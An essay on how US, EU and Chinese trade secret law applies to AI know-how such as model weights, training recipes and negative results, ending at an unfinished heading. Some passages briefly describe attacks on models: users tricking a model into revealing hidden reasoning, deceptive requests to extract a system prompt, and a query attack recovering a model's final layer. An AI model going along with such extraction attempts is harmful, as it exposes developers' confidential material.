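# Trade secret law and the protection of AI know-how

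## What AI developers keep secret and which laws protect it

A trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has economic value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The recipe for Coca-Cola is the usual example, but a customer list or a method of tempering steel can also qualify. Trade secret law prohibits misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing such information. The holder has no monopoly, because a competitor may sell the same drink if it develops the recipe independently or works it out by analysing a bottle it has bought (reverse engineering). This is partly why lawyers still disagree about whether a trade secret is property.

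Companies that build AI systems have come to depend on trade secret law. For much of the 2010s, their researchers published freely. But when OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its hardware, the make-up of its training data and its training method, citing competition and safety. AI know-how is undisclosed technical information of this kind about building and running AI systems. The law can protect know-how recorded in files much more easily than know-how people carry in their heads.

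### What the know-how consists of

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe them as the formula for the billions of numerical operations that turn a user's request into an answer. Weights need separate software to run them, but anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, so a copy of the weights is close to a copy of the product. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. The largest version had 65 billion weights, far too many to memorize, but at two bytes each they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies and, as Henderson and Lemley recount, eventually gave up as the model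 spread.

To train a model, a developer has to choose a data mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text to use. Meta disclosed in 2024 that the mixture for Llama 3 was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in other languages. Many competitors treat the equivalent figures as confidential. A developer also sets a schedule (when to change the mixture and how fast to adjust the weights at each stage) and, for training by trial and error, designs a reward, the rule that scores the model's attempts. For a maths problem, the reward could give points only for the right final answer or also for each sound step on the way. The code that implements such a choice may run to thousands of lines, but an engineer can remember the choice and describe it to someone else in conversation.

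Infrastructure designs cover how to join thousands of chips into one machine, divide the work among them and keep a training run going when some of them fail. Linwei Ding, then an engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the company's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its training infrastructure, intending to benefit China. A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026. In an article published by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York, the law firm Foley Hoag counts this as the first criminal conviction for theft of AI trade secrets. A senior engineer will remember the principles of such a system but is unlikely to remember thousands of pages of detail.

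A safety technique is a method for making a model behave as intended, testing it, monitoring it or preventing its misuse. A developer can publish the general idea of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons but withhold the examples that trained the filter and the score at which it blocks a question. Developers often have mixed motives for secrecy. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning that its models write before they answer, and when it introduced this practice in September 2024, it cited both its wish to monitor that reasoning and its competitive advantage. According to Henderson and Lemley, the company later threatened to ban users who tried to trick the model into showing its reasoning.

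Few AI developers publish what they tried without success. A rival with that knowledge can skip the experiments and save the computing costs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did describe two failed approaches in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1: scoring each intermediate step of a solution, and a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. Knowledge of failures is also the know-how that employees can most easily carry in their heads, because it can be stated in a sentence. Taking a file usually leaves a trace in a log, but the only sign of a remembered failure, if there is any, is that the new employer never runs certain experiments.

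People can also copy some of a model's value just by using it. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image and video generators, lists weights, architectures, training recipes and "aligned behaviors" among a developer's valuable assets. It identifies two ways a developer can lose them, outright theft and the copying of a model's abilities through queries, above all by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

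### Why patents and copyright leave gaps

Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to disclose publicly how the invention works. In return, the inventor may exclude everyone else from it, including independent inventors, for up to 20 years from the filing date. This suits ideas that a company plans to publish anyway. For example, Google obtained a US patent in 2019 on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which its researchers had published in 2017.

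Patent protection suits a training recipe badly. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and a decision often takes two years or more. The method may be out of date by then, and between publication and grant, rivals can read it without facing an enforceable patent. After the grant, the owner still has to find out who is using the method, which is hard when it is used inside another company's data centre and leaves no visible mark on the product. Steptoe's *Trade Secret Litigation Shows No Signs of Slowing*, a law firm's overview, contrasts patents, which require an application procedure, with trade secrets, which a company can create instantly and lose just as quickly.

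It is also uncertain what a patent can cover. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, first applied *Alice* to machine-learning patents in 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, according to *AI IP Year in Review*. The court held that using established machine-learning methods on a new kind of data is not enough to qualify for a patent. A real improvement in the methods may still qualify, so the ruling hurts companies that apply AI more than those that invent new ways of training it.

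Copyright generally does not protect methods. The US statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", however the author has written it down. Copyright covers the engineers' code, but a rival can read that code, understand the reward design and write new code that does the same thing without copying anything that copyright protects.

A thief who takes a model's weights copies them number for number, but Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not cover weights either. Their first reason is that US copyright requires a human author, and nobody writes the weights. People choose the data and the training procedure, and an automated process then sets billions of values. Henderson and Lemley compare this to the US Copyright Office's view of prompts, which the Office likened to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Their second reason is that weights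 are functional, since they make a machine work, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

A reasonable objection is that courts protect object code, which computers execute and hardly anyone reads, against literal copying, so they could protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike object code, are not a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote. They also doubt that weights qualify as a protected compilation of the training data, since developers mostly gather that data automatically from material they do not own, and the United States has no separate right in databases. This is a prediction about US law, made in 2024 and phrased as a likelihood, but a developer would still be unwise to rest a business on copyright in its weights.

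Contracts fill part of the gap, but terms of use bind only the people who agreed to them, not a stranger who finds a stolen file. Trade secret law can apply to some of these strangers. It covers methods as well as files and does not require a human author. However, the information must stay secret, so a company that releases its weights for anyone to download gives up trade secret protection for them.

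### The main laws

State law is the foundation of trade secret protection in the United States. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, issued the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1979 and amended it in 1985. Nearly every state has enacted a version of it. New York is the main exception and relies on judge-made rules.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 added a federal claim for misappropriation, which a trade secret holder can bring in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. AI systems almost always meet this requirement. State claims remain available, and plaintiffs often bring both.

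Prosecutors use an older statute, the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996, which makes trade secret theft a federal crime. It distinguishes theft for commercial advantage from economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government and carries heavier penalties.

Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on intellectual property, sets the international minimum standard for trade secret protection. It requires member states to protect undisclosed information against acquisition, use or disclosure "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The article binds governments, so a company whose secrets are stolen has to sue in a national court under national law.

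The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets common civil rules for the member states, which had until June 2018 to write them into national law. It expressly permits independent discovery and, unless a contract forbids it, reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. It leaves criminal penalties to each country.

China protects trade secrets under its Anti-Unfair Competition Law, enacted in 1993 and last revised in 2025. It prohibits obtaining secrets by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion or electronic intrusion, and using or disclosing secrets obtained in those ways. The online tracker *Trade Secret Litigation* lists a new Chinese trade secrets regulation effective 1 June 2026. As written, these laws look similar, but they differ in reach and in what a holder has to prove.

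### Three forbidden acts, three kinds of taker

Acquisition, use and disclosure are separate wrongs, and a person can commit one without the others. An engineer whose job includes working with a company's training configuration breaks no rule by opening it at work. Sending it to a personal account before resigning may be wrongful acquisition, and posting it online would be disclosure. If the engineer's next employer trains a model with it, that is use, but the employer is generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, where it came from.

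That condition matters a great deal in cases about departing employees, who had legitimate access to the secret and took it with them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over former xAI staff. A California federal judge dismissed the case in 2026 without leave to amend. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those former employees. The ruling concerned what OpenAI knew, not whether an employee took anything.

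An outside rival never had permission to see the secret, so the dispute tends to be over how the rival obtained it and whether that counts as improper means, such as theft, deception or espionage. In 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence filed suits against two other firms, Pathway Medical and Doximity. *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025), from the consulting firm Charles River Associates, summarises both suits as alleging theft of OpenEvidence's source code.

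A foreign state may pay an insider to steal trade secrets, break into a network to get them, or back a company that does either. It can also shield whoever stole them from any court that would hold them accountable.

Real cases do not fit these categories neatly. Ding was an employee, and the intended beneficiary was a foreign country. Apple's suit against OpenAI also named two former Apple employees and OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and alleged a coordinated scheme to speed OpenAI's move into consumer devices (Law360, *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). OpenAI later told the same judge that one of its former workers had taken files on an unreleased AI product to Apple (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Each company is thus both accuser and accused, and in both accounts the rival gained access through someone who changed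 jobs.

### How many lawsuits there are

CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counts 1,552 trade secret cases filed in US federal courts in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and the most in any year since the DTSA passed. In California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, federal trade secret suits rose 73%, from 120 to 208, according to Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026).

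AI cases are a small share of the total, but their number is growing faster. CRA searched new complaints for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found it in 36 cases from the first half of 2025, up from 20 in the first half of 2024. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) reports a further 92% increase from the first half of 2025 to the second. If that figure comes from the same keyword search, there were about 69 cases in the second half and about 105 for the year, or roughly one in fifteen federal trade secret suits.

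The keyword search behind these numbers includes any suit whose plaintiff describes its product as AI-powered, even if the stolen item was a price list, and it misses complaints that mention only machine learning. More companies describe themselves in AI terms every year, which would raise the count even if theft did not increase. The trend is probably real, given its size, but a count of suits over training methods or model weights would be far lower.

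Explanations for the rise in AI trade secret suits come mostly from lawyers who work on them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who point to the fierce competition for AI engineers and to how little other intellectual property protection the technology has. Chicago Lawyer (2026) also mentions the difficulty of maintaining patent protection. Both explanations fit the gaps in patent and copyright law, though neither publication measures how much of the rise they explain.

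Few of these suits produce a ruling on the merits. Of the 674 federal trade secret cases that ended in the first half of 2025, CRA classed about 65% as likely settlements and another 17% as procedural endings. Judges decided 34 before trial, half for each side. Only 20 went to trial, and the claimants won 16 of them. That 80% win rate is a poor guide to a developer's chances at the start of a dispute, because it covers only the 3% of cases that the parties did not settle and no judge threw out.

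## A ban on wrongful conduct instead of ownership

To win a trade secret suit, a company has to show that a rival obtained or used its method wrongfully, not just that the rival is using it. A patent owner does not have to prove wrongful conduct, because a patent can be enforced against anyone who uses the invention, including someone who invented it independently.

The holder of a trade secret has something weaker than ownership. The holder has a practical lead over competitors for as long as they don't know the secret, and a legal claim against anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the information by improper means, including breaking a duty of secrecy. The holder also has a claim against anyone who gets the information from such a person and knows, or has reason to know, where it came from.

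Everyone owes the holder of a trade secret a duty, but only to avoid certain conduct. The duty extends beyond particular individuals, such as employees who signed a confidentiality agreement, so a burglar who has never met the holder is liable too. A person who learns the secret without any such conduct may use it, sell it or publish it.

### One training method in four situations

Suppose a developer called Alder finds that its models learn mathematics with a third less computing if each failed problem reappears during training at intervals set by a particular formula. Alder keeps the formula secret and takes reasonable measures to protect it. The table shows who is liable in four situations, and who would be if Alder instead held a valid patent on the method.

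| What happens | Alder has a trade secret | Alder has a patent |
|---|---|---|
| A rival discovers the formula independently | Nobody | The rival, from its first use |
| A rival reverse engineers a product it obtained lawfully | Nobody, unless the rival broke a contract | The rival, from its first use |
| A thief sells the formula to an innocent buyer, who later learns of the theft | The thief, from the theft; the buyer, for what it does after it knows or should know | The buyer, from its first use |
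| An employee posts the formula online | The employee, from the posting; new users generally not, once the formula is common knowledge | Anyone who uses the method, from their first use |

Independent discovery can leave Alder worse off than the table shows. The rival may publish the formula, which ends the secret, or apply for a patent on it. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, points out that a second inventor who obtains a patent may even sue the first inventor, who kept the invention secret. Since 2011, US law has given the first inventor a defence if it was using the method commercially at least a year before the rival filed.

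Independent discovery is common in AI because many laboratories work on the same problems with similar tools. When DeepSeek published R1, Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. If he is right, OpenAI has no trade secret claim over those ideas. But a court may not accept a rival's word that its discovery was independent. If the rival hired one of Alder's engineers a month before the discovery, the court could infer copying, so a careful company keeps dated records of its experiments.

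Reverse engineering is a smaller threat to this secret because a finished model reveals little about the order of its training problems. If Alder sold training software that contained the formula, a buyer could lawfully study the program and extract the formula, unless a contract prohibited it. The law is less settled on whether questioning an AI service counts as studying a product.

The innocent buyer is the hardest case. Suppose a company called Birch buys the formula from a consultant in March, believing it to be the consultant's own work, and trains a model with it. In September, Alder's lawyers send Birch evidence that the consultant stole it. The consultant is liable from the day of the theft. Birch is not liable for its use between March and September, but it commits misappropriation if it trains another model with the formula in October or passes the formula on. Birch's liability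 could begin before September if it had reason to know of the theft, which is enough under both the DTSA and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. It might have had reason to know if, for example, the consultant had left Alder the week before the sale.

American law used to be more favorable to Birch. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law published in 1939, let a buyer who had paid in good faith carry on after receiving notice. The Uniform Act rejected that rule, although in exceptional circumstances a judge may still let such a buyer continue in return for a reasonable royalty. Under either rule, an innocent buyer can sometimes keep using a secret, whereas an innocent buyer of a stolen car never comes to own it.

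The statutes do not clearly settle what happens to the model that Birch trained before September. The nearest American precedent is *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), in which a California appeals court considered a customer that ran software built with another company's stolen source code. The court held that Intel had not used the secret, because it had only the finished program and had never seen the code. The judges compared it to someone who eats a pie without knowing the recipe. Birch's customers are in roughly the same position when they put questions to the model. Birch's own position is different because it made the model, and a court could decide either way about its continued sales. The EU Trade Secrets Directive restricts the sale of goods that benefit significantly from a misappropriated secret, but it is unclear whether this covers a model trained in good faith and offered as an online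 service.

In the last case, an unhappy employee posts the formula on a public forum. The employee is liable at once. A reader who copies it within the first hour, knowing that it is stolen, may be liable too, because posting information does not immediately make it generally known. In a 2004 dispute over code for unlocking DVDs, a California appeals court accepted that information could remain a trade secret after a posting that was obscure or brief enough, though the code had already spread too far. Lemley mentions a Nevada statute under which information released online still counts as secret if the owner gets it taken down within a reasonable time. A formula that fits in one sentence would probably become widely known long before then. Alder would keep its claim against the employee, who probably could not pay for the lost lead.

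### How courts and treaties describe the right

The classic statement of the conduct theory comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *E. I. du Pont de Nemours Powder Company v. Masland* (1917). Walter Masland had worked for du Pont and planned to manufacture artificial leather. Du Pont sued to stop him from using or revealing its secret processes. Masland replied that many of them were well known in the trade, and he wanted to show them to expert witnesses to help prove it. The case reached the Court as a conflict between du Pont's property and Masland's right to a full defence, but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes started from the confidence du Pont had placed in Masland. "The property may be denied but the confidence cannot be," he wrote. He reasoned that, whether or not du Pont had a valuable secret, Masland knew the facts because du Pont had trusted him with them.

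The Court ruled narrowly, allowing an order that temporarily kept the processes from the experts and leaving the trial judge to decide who needed to see them. Holmes's reasoning explains why a former employee must keep quiet, but not why a hacker must, since a hacker never accepted anyone's confidence.

*Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) concerned whether states could protect trade secrets, given that Congress had created a patent system that rewards disclosure. Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee, began research in 1949 on growing synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across, which nobody had done before. Some of its employees left for Bicron, which was formed in August 1969 and had a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. A trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets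 Kewanee claimed. An appeals court then held that federal patent law overrode Ohio's trade secret law.

The Supreme Court disagreed, largely because trade secret protection is weak. Chief Justice Warren Burger called patent law a barrier and trade secret law a sieve, because trade secret law allows independent invention and reverse engineering. An inventor with a clearly patentable invention would therefore rarely choose secrecy, and the patent system would lose little. On this reasoning, if Ohio had given Harshaw ownership of its methods against everyone, federal patent law would probably have preempted the state law.

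Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but doubted that inventors would choose secrecy as rarely as the majority expected, because a secret can last forever and a patent then lasted 17 years. AI developers' choices today support his doubt, at least for training methods, which they tend to keep secret. In dissent, Justice William Douglas quoted Holmes and concluded that a trade secret "has no property dimension". Douglas would have let Harshaw collect damages from the employees who broke their word, but he would not have permanently barred them from using the methods because he thought such a ban was too much like a patent without an end date.

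Ten years later, however, the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets recognised by state law can be property under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency. It argued that the agency would be taking its property if it disclosed the data or used them to assess competitors' products. The Court noted that a holder can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, and that the secret passes to a trustee in bankruptcy. It added that the holder loses the property right by revealing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

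Monsanto's victory was limited because it could claim compensation only for secrets it had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute expressly promised confidentiality. It could not reasonably have expected the agency to keep the rest confidential.

The Court tried to reconcile this with *Masland* by reasoning that Holmes had found the question of property irrelevant to that case. Lemley finds this argument weak, because Holmes's point was that du Pont could win without any property right. The two decisions conflict less in practice than in language. *Masland* concerns what a trusted employee may do, while the later decision concerns whether the government must pay for what it takes. Neither would help Alder against a rival that discovered the formula independently.

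The negotiators of TRIPS avoided the word "property" when they drafted Article 39, although the agreement elsewhere lists undisclosed information as a category of intellectual property. They based protection on an older treaty rule against unfair competition and referred to people with information "lawfully within their control" rather than to owners. A footnote gives examples of dishonest practices, such as breach of contract and breach of confidence. It also covers third parties who acquire a secret when they knew, or were grossly negligent in failing to know, that someone had obtained it through such practices. Gross negligence is harder to show than the American "reason to know", so a country could excuse Birch for ordinary carelessness in March and still comply with the treaty.

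The EU legislators were more explicit, writing in recital 16 of the Directive, part of its explanatory introduction, that in the interest of innovation and competition its provisions "should not create any exclusive right" to know-how. Wolters Kluwer's *Trade Secrets Without Property*, a review of a 2025 book on the subject, shows that the concern behind the recital is still current. According to the review, the book treats too much protection as a greater worry than too little, because companies could use secrecy claims to hold on to employees or to recreate a monopoly that patent law has refused them.

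### Whether trade secret law needs to exist

If contract law already deals with broken promises and criminal law with burglary, trade secret law may have nothing of its own to do. The American law professor Robert Bone argued as much in 1998, in *A New Look at Trade Secret Law*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate body of law needs a justification that contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and other general law do not already supply.
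2. Economic efficiency does not supply one. There is no evidence that inventors need an extra incentive where patents do not reach, and the incentive costs too much, partly because it encourages secrecy.
3. Fairness does not supply one either, because nobody has identified a right, or a coherent idea of fairness, that fits the law as it stands.
4. Those who appeal to "commercial morality" have not shown that businesses share the norms in question, or that enforcing them takes a special set of remedies.
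5. Most of what is good in trade secret law is available elsewhere, mainly in contract and tort.

Bone concluded that trade secret law is unjustified wherever it goes beyond those other fields. The standard example of it doing so is *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which a court held two photographers liable for taking pictures of a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane, although they had broken no other law. Bone recommended limiting protection mostly to contract. In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law*, a 2014 reply to critics, Bone still doubted that a separate trade secret law has any normative basis.

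An AI developer could accept much of this. Alder could still sue an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement, and prosecutors could still charge a hacker under computer crime law. Alder's main loss would be its claim against Birch, which had no agreement with Alder and didn't break into its systems. Contract may also be too weak a substitute for trade secret law in AI to support Bone's argument. Henderson and Lemley note that courts in some parts of the United States refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright does not protect. They think this casts doubt on the terms of use that developers attach to their models and outputs. Courts are more likely to enforce ordinary confidentiality agreements with staff.

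In his reply to Bone, Mark Lemley agrees that the conduct theory is close to empty, because it condemns "improper" behaviour without explaining what makes it improper. The court in *Christopher* called the flight a schoolboy's trick, but it is hard to see why photographing a plant is worse than walking through a competitor's shop to note the prices, which is legal. Contract cannot explain why strangers are liable, or why a breach can be a crime. Lemley instead treats trade secrets as intellectual property, which exists to encourage people to invent things and to share them.

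Trade secret law can reward inventors even though the right it gives them is not absolute, because an inventor may need only enough of a lead to recover the cost of the research. It also protects some know-how that patents do not, and it is cheaper to enforce. In 2007, the median legal fees for each side in a large case that went to trial were $5 million for patents and $1.75 million for trade secrets.

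Lemley argues that trade secret law discourages secrecy, which is surprising for a law that protects only secrets. Without a legal claim against the photographers, du Pont might have built a temporary roof over the whole construction site. Companies without legal protection spend too much on such precautions and share less with suppliers and new employees who could put the information to better use. Lemley cites a 1990 study by Robert Sherwood of businesses in Mexico and Brazil, where legal protection for secrets was weak. Firms there avoided outsourcing production if it meant revealing a process, and might hire trusted relatives over strangers who would do the job better.

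The law also makes it easier to sell an idea. A buyer won't pay for an idea without hearing it, but after hearing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. A confidentiality agreement can solve it, but many investors refuse to sign one before they know what they would be promising not to use. If courts will infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances, the inventor can explain the idea without a signed agreement.

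Lemley agrees with Bone that too much secrecy harms innovation, but he sees this as a reason to have trade secret law and to insist that the information really is secret. The inventor of a paper clip cannot sell it without revealing its design and needs no encouragement to disclose it, so trade secret law should leave such inventions to the patent system. Letting companies claim rights in public information as well would restrict knowledge that everyone already shares.

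The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. Lemley acknowledges that going to court in Mexico and Brazil could be impractical for several reasons, so Sherwood's firms may have been reacting to unreliable courts in general. There is also evidence on the other side. Laura Pedraza-Fariña's *Spill Your Trade Secrets* argues that innovation in some industries depends on engineers in different companies talking informally, and that strong trade secret rights are bad policy in those industries because they let managers stop the conversation. AI looks like one of those industries, given how much its researchers have gained from published papers and from one another.

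For AI know-how, Lemley's theory works best between parties that courts can reach. Developers run their models in data centres owned by cloud companies, which requires a good deal of trust, and a legal claim against misuse makes that arrangement safer. The theory works less well if the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, which will never appear in court. A developer that fears such a thief will spend heavily on security whatever the law provides.

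Eric Claeys defends a more traditional idea of property. In *Private Law Theory and Corrective Justice in Trade Secrecy* (2011), Claeys objects that the conduct theory can identify a wrong only if the interest it harmed is already known. Tort and contract law correct wrongs but do not define that interest, so it must have another source. Claeys thinks the best candidate is a limited form of property called a usufruct, a right to use something without owning it outright. Claeys's *Intellectual Usufructs* compares a trade secret to a riverside landowner's right to draw water. The landowner can object to some kinds of interference but does not own the river, and the neighbours may draw water too. The comparison accounts for independent discovery, which is hard to explain under other property theories.

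Treating a trade secret as a right to use information also has a consequence that AI developers would dislike, because such a right suggests that the holder ought to be using the information. Older American law required a company to show continuous use of its secret in business. The Uniform Act dropped that requirement and protects information with merely potential value. Claeys (2010), in *Use at Common Law and Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act*, argues that the older rule made more sense. If courts returned to that rule, Alder's formula would still qualify, since Alder uses it to train models. A list of training methods that Alder tried and abandoned might not qualify. Alder could answer that it uses the list every time it decides what to try next, but it would have a harder time defending a promising method that it had shelved for a future model.

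Jerome Reichman takes a middle position in *How trade secrecy law generates innovative know-how*. He accepts that the holder of a secret has a kind of property, but says this property is lead time, which the law protects only against dishonest conduct. In his view, compensation for a stolen secret should equal the value of the time an ordinary engineer would have needed to work it out honestly. Alder would do poorly under this measure if its rivals were a few months from the same formula, but it could recover far more if nobody else was close to finding it.

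## When AI know-how counts as a trade secret

Alder has to prove that its formula is a trade secret before a court considers how a rival obtained it. Defendants often dispute this first. Linwei Ding's lawyers, for example, argued that the documents he took from Google were not trade secrets, but the jury convicted him.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of Title 18, defines a trade secret for both the DTSA and the EEA. The definition begins with "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, whether or not anyone has written it down. That covers model weights, a data mixture and an idea in an engineer's head, so disputes are usually about the definition's other conditions. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), sets similar conditions in different words.

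| Condition | US federal law | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Not generally known | To others who could profit from its disclosure or use | Among people who normally deal with that kind of information |
| Not easy to find out | Not readily ascertainable by those others through proper means | Not readily accessible to those people |
| Valuable because secret | Independent economic value, actual or potential | Commercial value |
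| Guarded | Reasonable measures by the owner | Reasonable steps, under the circumstances, by whoever lawfully controls it |

### What competitors already know

Until 2016, the federal definition of a trade secret depended on whether "the public" knew the information. Congress then changed the test to whether people who could profit from the information knew it. The change matters for AI because the public has never heard of most methods for keeping a large training run stable. If engineers at every leading laboratory use one of these methods, it isn't a secret, even if nobody has published it. The result is the same under the EU test, which is based on what specialists know.

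Several companies can hold the same trade secret. If three laboratories discover Alder's formula separately and all keep it secret, each may still have a trade secret. The law does not specify how many holders it takes for information to become generally known.

Much AI know-how is an unpublished combination of published parts. Suppose Alder trains its models on public web pages, filters them by a method from a 2024 paper, and scores answers with a reward that DeepSeek described. Anyone can read about each part, but outsiders don't know which of several hundred published methods Alder chose, in what order it applies them, or with what settings. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, allows such a combination to be a trade secret if someone has put it together "in a novel way",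 even when every part is generally known. Under the Directive, too, the secret can lie in the "precise configuration and assembly" of components.

However, a mere list of familiar techniques would probably not qualify as a trade secret. In *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers* (1965), a federal appeals court in New York protected a combination of known elements because they formed a unified process that gave its owner a competitive advantage. Alder would therefore have a stronger claim if it showed how the parts of its recipe depend on one another. For example, it might have found that the filter helps only when training starts with short problems, and that the published reward settings make the model worse on this data.

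Even a well-kept secret ends if a rival publishes it. Suppose Alder starts using its formula in January, and in July a rival that discovered it independently describes it in a paper. From then on, anyone who reads the paper may use the formula, and Alder can't make it secret again. Alder keeps its claim against an employee who sold the formula in March, because the formula was still secret then. But under recital 27 of the Directive, a court order against using a secret should not be enforceable once the information is public for reasons not attributable to the defendant.

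Part of OpenAI's method for training o1 may have lost its secrecy in a similar way. Mark Chen wrote that DeepSeek had found some of the same core ideas. If he is right, those ideas stayed secret for only about four months after o1's release, until the R1 paper described them. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or its full training code, so such details could remain secret at both companies.

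### What competitors could easily find out

Information that competitors don't know can still fail the test if they could find it lawfully without much time, expense or effort. The official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act give the example of information available in trade journals or reference books. California left "readily ascertainable" out of its version of the definition, so a defendant there has to raise this as a defence. Under the DTSA, the plaintiff has to prove that the information was not readily ascertainable.

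Weights behind a paid service easily pass this test, because customers receive answers to their questions but never the file containing the weights. The law professor Camilla Hrdy writes in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets, and notes that OpenAI has released them for its open models but not for its others. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025), Hrdy recalls that several members of a 2023 conference panel laughed when she asked whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT.

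Outsiders can learn something about weights, though. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 on queries to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models. One layer is a small fraction of a model and does not run by itself. A developer suing over a copied set of weights could still show that no customer could have obtained the whole set this way.

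A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user's conversation begins, is much easier to extract. OpenEvidence, which calls its system prompt a "crown jewel", has sued over alleged attempts to extract it by sending the model deceptive requests. The statutory test is what people can find out through *proper* means, so an easily extracted prompt may still qualify as a trade secret if a court considers such requests improper. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts could instead treat them as closer to ordinary reverse engineering.

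AI may also make other companies' secrets easier to work out. DLA Piper's *AI shockwave to come in trade secret disputes* (2026) predicts that defendants will give a model patents, publications and redacted court documents, ask it to fill in the gaps, and argue that the secret was easy to discover all along. Chicago Lawyer calls the meaning of "readily ascertainable" a "fast-moving target in the AI age".

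Such a demonstration would need careful checking, because a person who already knows Alder's formula can steer a model towards it without meaning to, and a model released after the alleged theft may have learned from later papers. A fairer test would use a model and documents from before the alleged theft, with prompts written by someone who had never seen the formula. Alder would have a serious problem if the model then produced the formula among five suggestions. With five thousand suggestions, a competitor would still have to find out which one worked, and testing them could cost more than Alder's original research.

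### Value that depends on secrecy

To be a trade secret, information must be valuable *because* competitors lack it. The weights of a leading model clearly meet this condition, since customers pay for access partly because they cannot run the model themselves. The weights can lose this value without leaking if a better model becomes free for anyone to download. The old weights may then be worth little to a competitor, although a competitor might still learn something from them about how the developer trains its newer models.

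Records of failed training runs are a harder case. They are a form of what lawyers call negative know-how, or knowledge of what does not work. The federal statute does not mention negative know-how, but it accepts "potential" value and does not require the owner to use the information. The official comment to the Uniform Act explicitly states that the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work could be very valuable to a competitor. The Directive does not mention failures either, but under recital 14, information has commercial value where a wrongful taking would harm the holder's "scientific and technical potential" or ability to compete.

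Suppose Alder spent $4 million on three training schedules that all made its models unstable. To show that its records of them are valuable, Alder would need evidence that a competitor without the records might have tried the same schedules. An instability that any experienced engineer would have predicted adds little to the records' value. In *Yield Dynamics v. TEA Systems* (2007), a California appeals court ruled against a company that had shown its software routines were useful and saved time, but not that they gave anyone a significant economic advantage.

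The objection to protecting negative know-how is that people can't choose to forget that something failed. An engineer barred from using that knowledge would have to repeat the failed experiment at the new employer or avoid the subject. During *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to have a lobotomy before starting the next job.

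This objection is strong against a claim over one remembered lesson but much weaker against a claim over a copied log of 300 runs, with the settings and results of each. Failure in machine learning often depends on scale, and a method that damages a small model may help a large one. The log shows the scale at which a method stopped failing, which may be worth more than knowing only that it failed.

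### Reasonable measures and AI assistants

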